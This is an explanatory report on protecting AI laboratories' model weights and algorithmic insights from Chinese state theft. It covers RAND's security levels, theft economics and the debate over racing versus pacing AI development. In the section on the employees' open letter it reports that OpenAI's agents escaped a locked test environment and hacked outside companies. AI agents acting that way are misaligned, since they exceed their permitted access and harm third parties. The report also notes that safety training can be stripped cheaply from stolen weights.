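# AI Laboratory Security and the US-China Competition over Frontier Models and Computing Power

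## What can be taken from an AI laboratory, and how its protection is graded

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models are at serious risk from Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale, though Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The same day the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used AI tools to break into several US government agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

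The laboratories' most valuable products are frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached at their time. American laboratories lead Chinese ones, though the size of the lead is disputed. People who want stricter security often argue that a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build is worth little if a state attacker (a hacking or espionage operation that a government runs or backs) can copy what the laboratories built. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the attacker takes. A rival could want the trained model, the know-how behind it, the answers it gives to customers, or the computers it runs on. These differ in how they can be taken, what the new holder can do with them, and whether the owner can undo the loss.

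### What a rival could want

A trained model is stored as a file. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well, and those numbers hold everything it has learned. In *Security*, a talk on protecting laboratories, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices that are stored mostly in data centres, though she added that some researchers still kept copies on their laptops. The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) estimates that a frontier model's file runs to terabytes. The five-level scale in the Financial Times story comes from RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues.

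According to RAND, anyone who has a model's weights needs only two other things to use it. One is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is enough compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Running a model costs far less than training one. The study's figures, from early 2024, include reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. Because the running cost grows with use, a country that wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of people would still need a lot of chips.

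A thief who has a model's weights can also remove its safety training. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on graded access to AI, cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute. Llama 2 is an old model, and the cost may differ for a current frontier model. But several such experiments support the general point that safety training can be removed cheaply once someone has the weights.

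The loss of weights is permanent because the owner cannot make the thief delete the stolen copy. The owner still has its own copy, so nothing visibly goes missing. By 2024, RAND had counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Access to a model's outputs is much less valuable, and laboratories already sell it to customers. Someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a different model, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones, but the legitimacy of distilling a model without its owner's permission is disputed. The new model may perform much worse than the original, but whoever trained it owns it and can run it unmonitored. RAND counts unauthorised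 distillation as a way of stealing a model, along with model extraction, the attempt to reconstruct a model's weights from its answers. Most of the experts its researchers consulted agreed that they did not know how feasible such attacks were.

A laboratory can partly undo this loss. It can stop further copying by closing accounts, capping the number of queries or blocking suspicious ones, but it cannot recall the answers it has already given or any model trained on them.

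Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building better models. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes those that improve a model's main training, those that improve the model afterwards, and those that make a finished model run faster or answer better. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, belongs to the first group.

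A stolen insight can improve every model its holder builds from then on, although it does not include a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A rival who had obtained the method before its inventors published it could have improved each generation of language models it trained afterwards.

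The study also gives a rough idea of how much compute algorithmic insights can replace. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year over roughly the same period. Measured in doublings, better algorithms therefore accounted for about two fifths of the combined growth.

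Nobody can make a rival forget a technique, so this loss is irreversible too. But an insight gives an advantage only until something better replaces it or another laboratory discovers it independently, which can take weeks or years. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly argues that once somebody has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. If that is right, security delays rivals, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts.

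Of the four, only compute cannot be copied. A rival that wants more chips has to buy or rent them, so the United States relies mainly on export controls (rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China) rather than laboratory security. The loss of compute is also the easiest to reverse, because a cloud provider can cut off a tenant and a government can stop future shipments, although chips already delivered will keep working.

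Compute still matters for laboratory security because the value of anything else a thief steals depends on it. Running stolen weights takes chips, and using a stolen training recipe takes many more, plus data and good engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap.

### Weights that anyone can download

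Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Companies disagree about the practice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that favour closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face among those that favour open ones.

Guarding a developer's copy of a published model against theft serves no purpose, because the file is already public. RAND leaves published models out of its framework for this reason, and Thiergart set them aside in her talk as "a whole other situation". The remaining issues are the developer's decision to publish and whether the model's risks justify controlling who gets it.

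Theft and publication also differ in who gets the weights. A state that steals a model has good reason to hide the theft and not share the model, so one adversary gains and the developer may never find out. Publication also gives the weights to adversaries, but allies, researchers and businesses get them too, and everyone knows they are available. An argument against letting China steal a model is therefore not necessarily an argument against publishing one, or vice versa.

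Neither can be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on advanced open-weight models, describes this as having "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that developers should test for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before any release.

How worrying this is depends on the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if capabilities grew. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning seems slightly too strong. Several years of open releases without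 a catastrophe are some evidence about models of the strength released so far, though poor evidence about the much stronger models that people argue about.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND tried to work out how much protection weights meant to stay secret need against attackers of different strengths. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They first sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which a laboratory reaches when it can probably stop attackers of that class. The table gives the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

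| Class and level | Resources behind one operation | Example of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | A disgruntled employee |
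| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus the legal cover and infrastructure of a state | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state access built up over decades | One of the most capable states, pursuing one of its top priorities |

Attackers' budgets grow tenfold from class 3 to class 4 and a hundredfold from class 4 to class 5, so a laboratory that has reached SL4 may still be far from SL5.

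The classes also describe operations, not countries, so whether a laboratory could "stop China" depends on the operation. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year but only a handful in class 5. The same Chinese agency could mount either kind against a laboratory, depending on how badly Beijing wanted the model.

The researchers then listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine broad categories:

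- running unauthorised code
- compromising login credentials
- undermining the access controls
- bypassing those controls altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining access to hard-to-reach data or networks
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

Experts rated each of the 38 attacks from 1 to 5 by how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Each defensive measure then went into the lowest security level at which the attack it counters scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for attacker classes 1 to 3 and higher for class 4 or 5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered those eight.

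SL1 and SL2 consist of good ordinary security practice, applied thoroughly. Neither covers insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2.

At SL3, a laboratory must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. It keeps the weights in a few central places, gives fewer people access to them, and lets those people work only through software that makes copying difficult. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

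SL4 has to protect against professional state operations, which may have a large stock of software flaws that nobody else has discovered. Software safeguards alone are therefore no longer enough at the critical points, and hardware has to enforce them. For example, hardware can limit how fast data leaves the system, which slows the theft of a file of several terabytes. It can also protect data while a chip is processing it, which is called confidential computing. The number of independent layers of defense rises to four, and the company has to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

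SL5 requires eight layers of security. The weights must be kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies in production use. Protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive top-secret material, and hardware and software may come only from the laboratory itself or from extremely reliable suppliers.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Serving paying customers is a large part of the difficulty, because a model that answers the public over the internet cannot run on an isolated network. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 by about 2028. She listed as an open question whether a laboratory could still serve a model at all under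 SL5.

The scale deserves some caution, mainly because it rests on expert judgement, not trial break-ins. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter for China. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. The scale's wording reflects this disagreement. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, whereas an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most top-priority ones.

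RAND also offers the levels as a rough calibration and says explicitly that they are not a certification standard. A news story that puts a company at SL3 is reporting someone's assessment, and another competent assessor might disagree. Still, the scale gives companies and governments a common vocabulary they had lacked. RAND designed it to fit the voluntary policies in which laboratories promise stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025.

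### Why insights are harder to contain

RAND's 2024 framework covers only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a corresponding framework for insights on 20 July 2026, drawing on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts. It keeps RAND's five classes of attacker and adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

Weights are in some ways easier to defend than insights, because the file is enormous, sits in known places, and hardly anyone needs to read all of it. An insight may be only a few lines of code, and it exists in the codebase, documents, messages, slides, and the heads of everybody who works with it. The most valuable insights are no bulkier than the rest. Workshop participants pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

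The study lists 44 ways an insight can get out, six of them specific to insights. Experts judged several of the 44 feasible even for a class 1 amateur, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people, including loyal employees who say too much at a conference.

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people, or none, hold all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with an access list, and a programme to detect insider threats. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the laboratory restricts employees' foreign travel and reviews their social media posts. ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, prohibits remote work on the protected insights, and includes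 on-site living quarters.

These rules apply to people, while the rules for weights apply mostly to a file. They also hinder research more, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Most experts with an intelligence background thought measures such as shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Neither group seriously disputed that the strictest levels would be expensive and disruptive.

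A laboratory need not protect its weights and its insights equally. It could reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Protecting insights more strongly than weights makes less sense, because weights reveal some of the techniques that produced them. Each insight level therefore assumes suitable protection for the weights as well.

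Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve this treatment, which leaves the decision to laboratories. The buildings and staff vetting that ISL5 requires can take years to arrange, so a laboratory has to commit to them long before it knows which future discoveries will be worth hiding, or for how long.

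## The view that the laboratories must be locked down to keep the American lead

Compartments, isolated networks and on-site living quarters would cost AI laboratories a lot of money and speed. The people who think this is worth paying mostly argue from competition with China. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI will weigh heavily in military and economic power, so it matters which country has the best models.
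2. The American lead rests largely on model weights and algorithmic insights, which a rival can copy.
3. Export controls on chips make copying more attractive to China, because theft can replace what it cannot buy.
4. Strong security takes years to build, so laboratories have to start before they need it.

They conclude that laboratories should start building defences against state attackers now, and most of them add that the government will have to help.

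The premise about power has plenty of support. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American military, intelligence and economic leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it benefits if senators believe this. Lohn (2026) gave a narrower reason in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He said China had little motive to steal AI until recently, but the leading models now offer a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. His example was Anthropic's Mythos. China could not try the model at the time, so it would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. He added that the AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which a state hacker would want even without the model.

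### Algorithmic secrets now, weights soon

The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought laboratories might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, by about 2027. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, but stealing a model that could do AI research by itself would be a disaster. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the model to start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. Both countries would then have to race through this period with no time to make sure their systems were safe.

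Aschenbrenner argued that weights would become worth stealing in a few years, but that algorithmic insights already were, because the laboratories were then inventing the methods behind AGI. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. At that rate, two years of secret progress are worth ten times as much compute, and four years are worth a hundred times as much. He guessed that chip controls raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs about threefold, an increase that one year of leaked insights would cancel out.

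The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every insight that an American laboratory keeps secret as one that China lacks. Chinese researchers make discoveries too, so secrecy protects an advantage only in what they would not have found in the meantime. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told the House select committee on China that Chinese frontier AI was generally thought to be about seven months behind. At the rate Aschenbrenner used, seven months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to only about a doubling of compute.

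Aschenbrenner also predicted that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. The size of the American lead cannot settle whether he was right, because espionage would narrow it, but so would distillation, published research and good Chinese engineering. Mahmood emphasizes theft and describes a state-backed campaign to extract American technology, but grants that Chinese companies have sometimes competed legitimately.

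RAND's study of algorithmic insights warns that theft could let an adversary make years of AI progress in a shorter time. That seems plausible for a country far behind. A rival seven months behind has much less to gain from any one theft, though it could gain repeatedly if it kept its access.

The case for urgency is that security takes years to build. Aschenbrenner argued that state-proof protection for weights would require new hardware, redesigned data centres and several rounds of trial and error. If AGI was three or four years away and the protection took about as long, the work had to begin immediately. A country that started late would have to choose between pressing ahead and letting China take the model, or waiting for the security work to finish and perhaps losing its lead.

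He doubted that companies could do this alone. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still take the weights if that was its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the probability down to single digits. This is one unnamed person's guess, but it fits RAND's view that laboratories would need help from national security agencies at the highest level. War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, carried a similar argument, comparing the laboratories to private nuclear facilities and rejecting the idea that rules requiring companies to disclose more about their models would stop spies.

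### What a thief saves

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, recommended strong export controls on advanced chips in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a written statement to a Senate subcommittee, together with cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts to prevent the theft of large models. The two measures belong together because a country that cannot get the chips to train a model may still be able to steal a trained one.

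Matheny was blunter in his spoken testimony at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He worried about new cyber and biological weapons developed with AI, and thought they would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. In his opinion, the strongest argument for pausing AI development was that the laboratories needed to fix their cybersecurity.

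Stealing a model makes financial sense only if theft costs little enough compared with training. Matheny's written statement gives no prices, but later figures allow a rough comparison. RAND's attacker classes allow up to $10 million for a standard state operation. The table compares that with the reported training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and with the cost of frontier training runs in 2025, which AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes as approaching $1 billion. An attempt breaks even when its chance of success equals the cost of the operation divided by the cost of training.

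| Model | Training cost | Training cost as a multiple of a $10 million operation | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $78 million | About 8 | About 13% |
| Gemini Ultra | Nearly $200 million | About 20 | About 5% |
| A frontier model in 2025 | Approaching $1 billion | About 100 | About 1% |

So rising training costs make theft attractive even when it will probably fail. Laboratories could realistically aim to stop standard operations, which would force attackers to mount top-priority ones. A top-priority state operation can cost up to $1 billion, about as much as the 2025 training run, so this level of security would remove much of the financial motive for theft even if it could not stop every attack.

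These numbers are very rough. The budgets are upper limits, and an agency can reuse tools and access from one operation in the next. Training costs leave out salaries and failed experiments, so they understate what a model costs to develop. Chip controls also make stealing a model more valuable, because if China cannot buy enough chips at any price, avoiding a training run is worth more than the run would have cost.

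On the other hand, a stolen model becomes outdated. If Chinese developers would have matched it seven months later anyway, the theft gains them seven months, after which they must train the next model or steal again. The thief's saving is therefore a poor estimate of the American loss, which could be much smaller or, if Aschenbrenner is right about automated research, much larger.

### The record of industrial espionage

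Heiding and Inglis's Foreign Affairs article, *America's Endangered AI* (2026), relies on history more than on predictions about AGI. It treats AI as the next and largest target in a long run of Chinese industrial espionage. Researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have catalogued more than 300 severe incidents from 1995 to 2024. In one of the article's examples, the Chinese company Sinovel stole wind-turbine control software from American Superconductor in 2011. American Superconductor lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value, and Sinovel later sold turbines containing the stolen software to the United States.

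A talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the F-35 fighter as another example. The fighter was a target of Chinese theft even though the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone. A project can evidently lose its designs even when it is expensive and important and the people responsible for it have every reason to protect it.

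The precedents make theft believable, but they are weaker evidence about its consequences. Heiding and Inglis also cite Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company that Chinese hackers breached in 2004. Nortel declared bankruptcy in 2009, and Huawei then took over much of its place in the market. But Nortel had other serious problems, including an accounting scandal, so it is hard to know how much the hack mattered. Heiding and Inglis also remark that the United States failed to protect its technology in every one of the 300 incidents, but a catalogue of successful thefts contains only failures of defence, so it cannot show how often defence works.

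Heiding and Inglis propose remedies covering "chips, wires, and humans". Manufacturers would track where controlled chips go. Operators would monitor what leaves their data centres and rerun a small sample of a model's answers on a trusted machine to check for tampering. Several employees would have to approve access to the most sensitive weights, as Anthropic reportedly requires already. Heiding and Inglis also want binding minimum rules for laboratories, and a declared policy of responding to large-scale theft of AI with sanctions, prosecution and, if necessary, cyber operations.

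### Models that no customer can use

A laboratory's best model is often unreleased. In August 2025 AI Frontiers cited an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Companies hold models back for safety testing. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since a model that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more to it than the revenue from selling access.

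A thief who steals an internal model reaches the frontier immediately instead of staying behind while waiting for a public release. Internal models increasingly help build their successors, so the damage could also carry over to later generations. An attacker who can copy a model during development may also be able to sabotage it, and a corrupted model could corrupt the ones it helps train. This is a good reason for strong security even for someone who doubts that the race with China is close.

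Guarding weights protects the most before customers have access to a model. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around the defences that companies have built for their weights (CNAS, 2026). This seriously limits what a lock-down can achieve for a model on sale, but outsiders would have to break in to query a model that only employees can use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese companies with such access could distil the model into smaller, cheaper ones, and so avoid some of the effect of chip controls.

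AI Frontiers gives three reasons why companies will underinvest in security if left to themselves. The highest security level is too expensive for any single company. Some of the work, such as fixing flaws in shared open-source software, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. And companies tend to act after a breach, when it is too late to start checking every component and supplier.

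### Does a lead of months decide anything?

If the American lead is about seven months, its value depends on how AI develops. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes two possible futures. In one, progress leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and even a narrow lead could be decisive. In the other, AI becomes excellent at mathematics or coding but remains weak at judgement or physical work, and progress eventually slows. A country would then do better to concentrate on putting AI to use.

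Aschenbrenner expects the first, and thinks that even months of lead on superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. This depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader's research becomes five times faster once its models reach some threshold, and the follower reaches the same threshold seven months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old pace. If research never speeds up, the leader is still only seven months ahead. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

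Even without superintelligence, a lead of a few months could matter where the advantage comes from going first, most clearly in cybersecurity. AI Frontiers suggests that defenders use the months before a model's release to find and fix vulnerabilities that attackers could later exploit with it. A state that stole the model at the start of that period could attack before the repairs were finished. In most of the economy, a lead of months probably matters much less, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. For example, a factory is unlikely to fail because its model is seven months older than its competitor's.

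Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead for safety reasons. He thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while one to two months would leave none. A seven-month lead is already shorter than the one to two years he considers reasonable. Locking down the laboratories might preserve the remaining lead, but it could lengthen it only if Chinese progress currently depends heavily on theft.

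### Would anyone notice a theft?

In 2024 there was good reason to doubt that laboratories would notice a first theft, so waiting for one as a warning was risky. Edouard Harris, technology chief of Gladstone AI, and his brother investigated AI safety in coordination with the State Department. They found minimal security measures and cavalier attitudes among AI professionals, according to The Washington Times (2024). Some researchers worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks, and some ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

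The brothers worried partly that experimenters might lose control of an AI, but a company that does not know what its staff are running on their laptops is also unlikely to know what has been copied from those laptops. These findings are weak evidence about detection today, because they describe the laboratories' habits more than two years ago, and CNAS says that American companies have since invested heavily in protecting their weights.

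AI Frontiers mentions a hacker, with no known ties to a foreign government, who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. Other intrusions may remain unknown, and the known cases are little help in estimating how many there are. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said in 2024 that he assumed China had fully penetrated every American laboratory and was downloading all their research and code each night. This assumption is difficult to test, but China's seven-month lag is some evidence against it. If Chinese developers had all the code all along, their shortage of chips would have to explain most of the gap.

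The government might not notice a theft either. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, imagines a theft that the victim notices. In early 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of the best model built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company. An AI system monitoring the company's network spots an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House, but the weights are already gone. The president authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, which do little damage. The scenario is a detailed guess by people who expected very fast progress, not evidence that such a theft would succeed or be noticed.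 It is useful mainly for illustrating how little a victim can do once the weights have been stolen.

Detecting theft would still be useful. Heiding and Inglis want to deter theft by threatening retaliation, but that threat would do little to deter a thief who expects the theft to go unnoticed. Detection would work better for model weights than for insights, because people can pass on insights in conversation without triggering an alarm.

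### Whether secrets will keep, and at what price

Some critics think the secrets will get out whatever the laboratories do. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked critical information to foreign spies. Josh Lospinoso, head of the defence technology company Shift5, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2023 that guarding models gives only a "time advantage", because the knowledge will spread eventually.

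People who favour a lock-down can accept most of this. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. Even leaky secrecy may explain part of that delay, though not all of it. Aschenbrenner also notes that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely. He also believed that China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and that American security therefore only had to improve faster than Chinese espionage intensified.

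Another objection is that strict security would slow American laboratories until they lost the lead anyway. Aschenbrenner replies that each company fears losing ground to its American competitors, but the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay. He would rather have the American lead grow at 90% of its former speed than lose all of it to Chinese theft.

That comparison assumes that everything leaks immediately without the extra security. Under a less extreme assumption, a 10% slowdown would lose the laboratories 1.2 months of progress a year, so the security would be worthwhile if it kept China from gaining more than that through theft. That threshold is low if theft is as valuable as he believes, but his 10% is only an example. A 30% slowdown would lose 3.6 months a year, about half of the present lead, and the strictest measures might well be that disruptive.

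Sudden restrictions can be very disruptive. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by switching off both models for every customer (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). The government later removed the controls (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). The order restricted who could use the models and did not make their files harder to steal, but requiring security clearances for all research staff would create a similar problem for any laboratory that employs many foreigners.

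Aschenbrenner would probably take this as support for starting early. He expected the government to demand a crackdown sooner or later, and thought laboratories would lose far less time by tightening security in stages than by being forced to do it all at once. He also thought the United States could not let its secrets leak and rely on moving faster to stay ahead, because China might be able to build power plants and data centres more quickly. If both countries had equally good models, the one with more computing power would have the advantage.

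## The view that security makes a slower pace and an agreement possible

Some people want the same isolated networks and vetted staff so that the United States can slow down. They think advanced AI could be dangerous whoever builds it, and that the leading developer should use its lead to make its systems safe before it makes them stronger. It can do this only if nobody catches up by stealing its technology in the meantime.

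Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and stops improving its model for three months to work on safety. Suppose also that the two otherwise progress at the same speed and the rival has enough chips to build on whatever it steals. The table shows the laboratory's position at the end of the three months.

| | Laboratory continues at full speed | Laboratory spends three months on safety |
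|---|---|---|
| No theft | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| Theft on the first day | Level | 3 months behind |
| Theft on the last day | Level | Level |

A theft eliminates a laboratory's lead whether or not the laboratory slows down, but it can put the laboratory behind only if the laboratory has slowed down. Managers who expect a theft therefore have a reason not to pause, even if they believe the safety work is necessary. If they will accept a one in ten chance of falling behind, they need security that keeps the chance of an early theft below one in ten. Detection can also limit how far behind they fall during a three-month slowdown. A laboratory that discovers the theft after a month can return to full speed and will be only one month behind, while one that never discovers it will spend all three months relying on a lead it no longer has. In either case, the rival has a copy of the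 model from before the safety work.

The example probably exaggerates the disadvantage of a pause, because Chinese developers make some of their progress by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American ones. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and would slow down somewhat too.

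ChinaTalk also considers a plan in which American laboratories keep building at full speed but hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing. If following American models gains China about six months, the delay would deprive its developers of about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. But ChinaTalk counts stealing secrets and weights as a way of following. Because the American lead would consist largely of unreleased models, this plan would depend on security even more than a three-month pause does.

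### What the employees and Amodei ask for

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had signed it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

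The one-sentence letter asks Washington to back work with other countries on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. Nolan describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, although CNN's headline makes it sound like a demand to slow down immediately. OpenAI read the letter as Nolan did. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company endorsed the effort and said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

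The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, answered the letter with 23 recommendations, some of which connect the letter to laboratory security. IFP wants the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft, and to test those guidelines in a government facility. It also wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

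In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models now, though without halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the July break-in suggested what a more capable group of misbehaving agents might do. He thought an extra year or two spent making models reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

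His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, the governments of those countries try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

The American lead limits how far the second step can go. Amodei writes that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he therefore calls for as large a lead as possible, to give democracies "breathing room". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection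 against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In this plan, securing model weights and limiting chip sales serve the same purpose, since both let the United States slow down for longer without falling behind.

Amodei says a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding. If nothing went wrong, he says, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Building drones also takes minerals, factories and engineers, so a somewhat better model would not by itself make China dominant. If a short Chinese lead would do little harm, an American laboratory could risk a longer pause.

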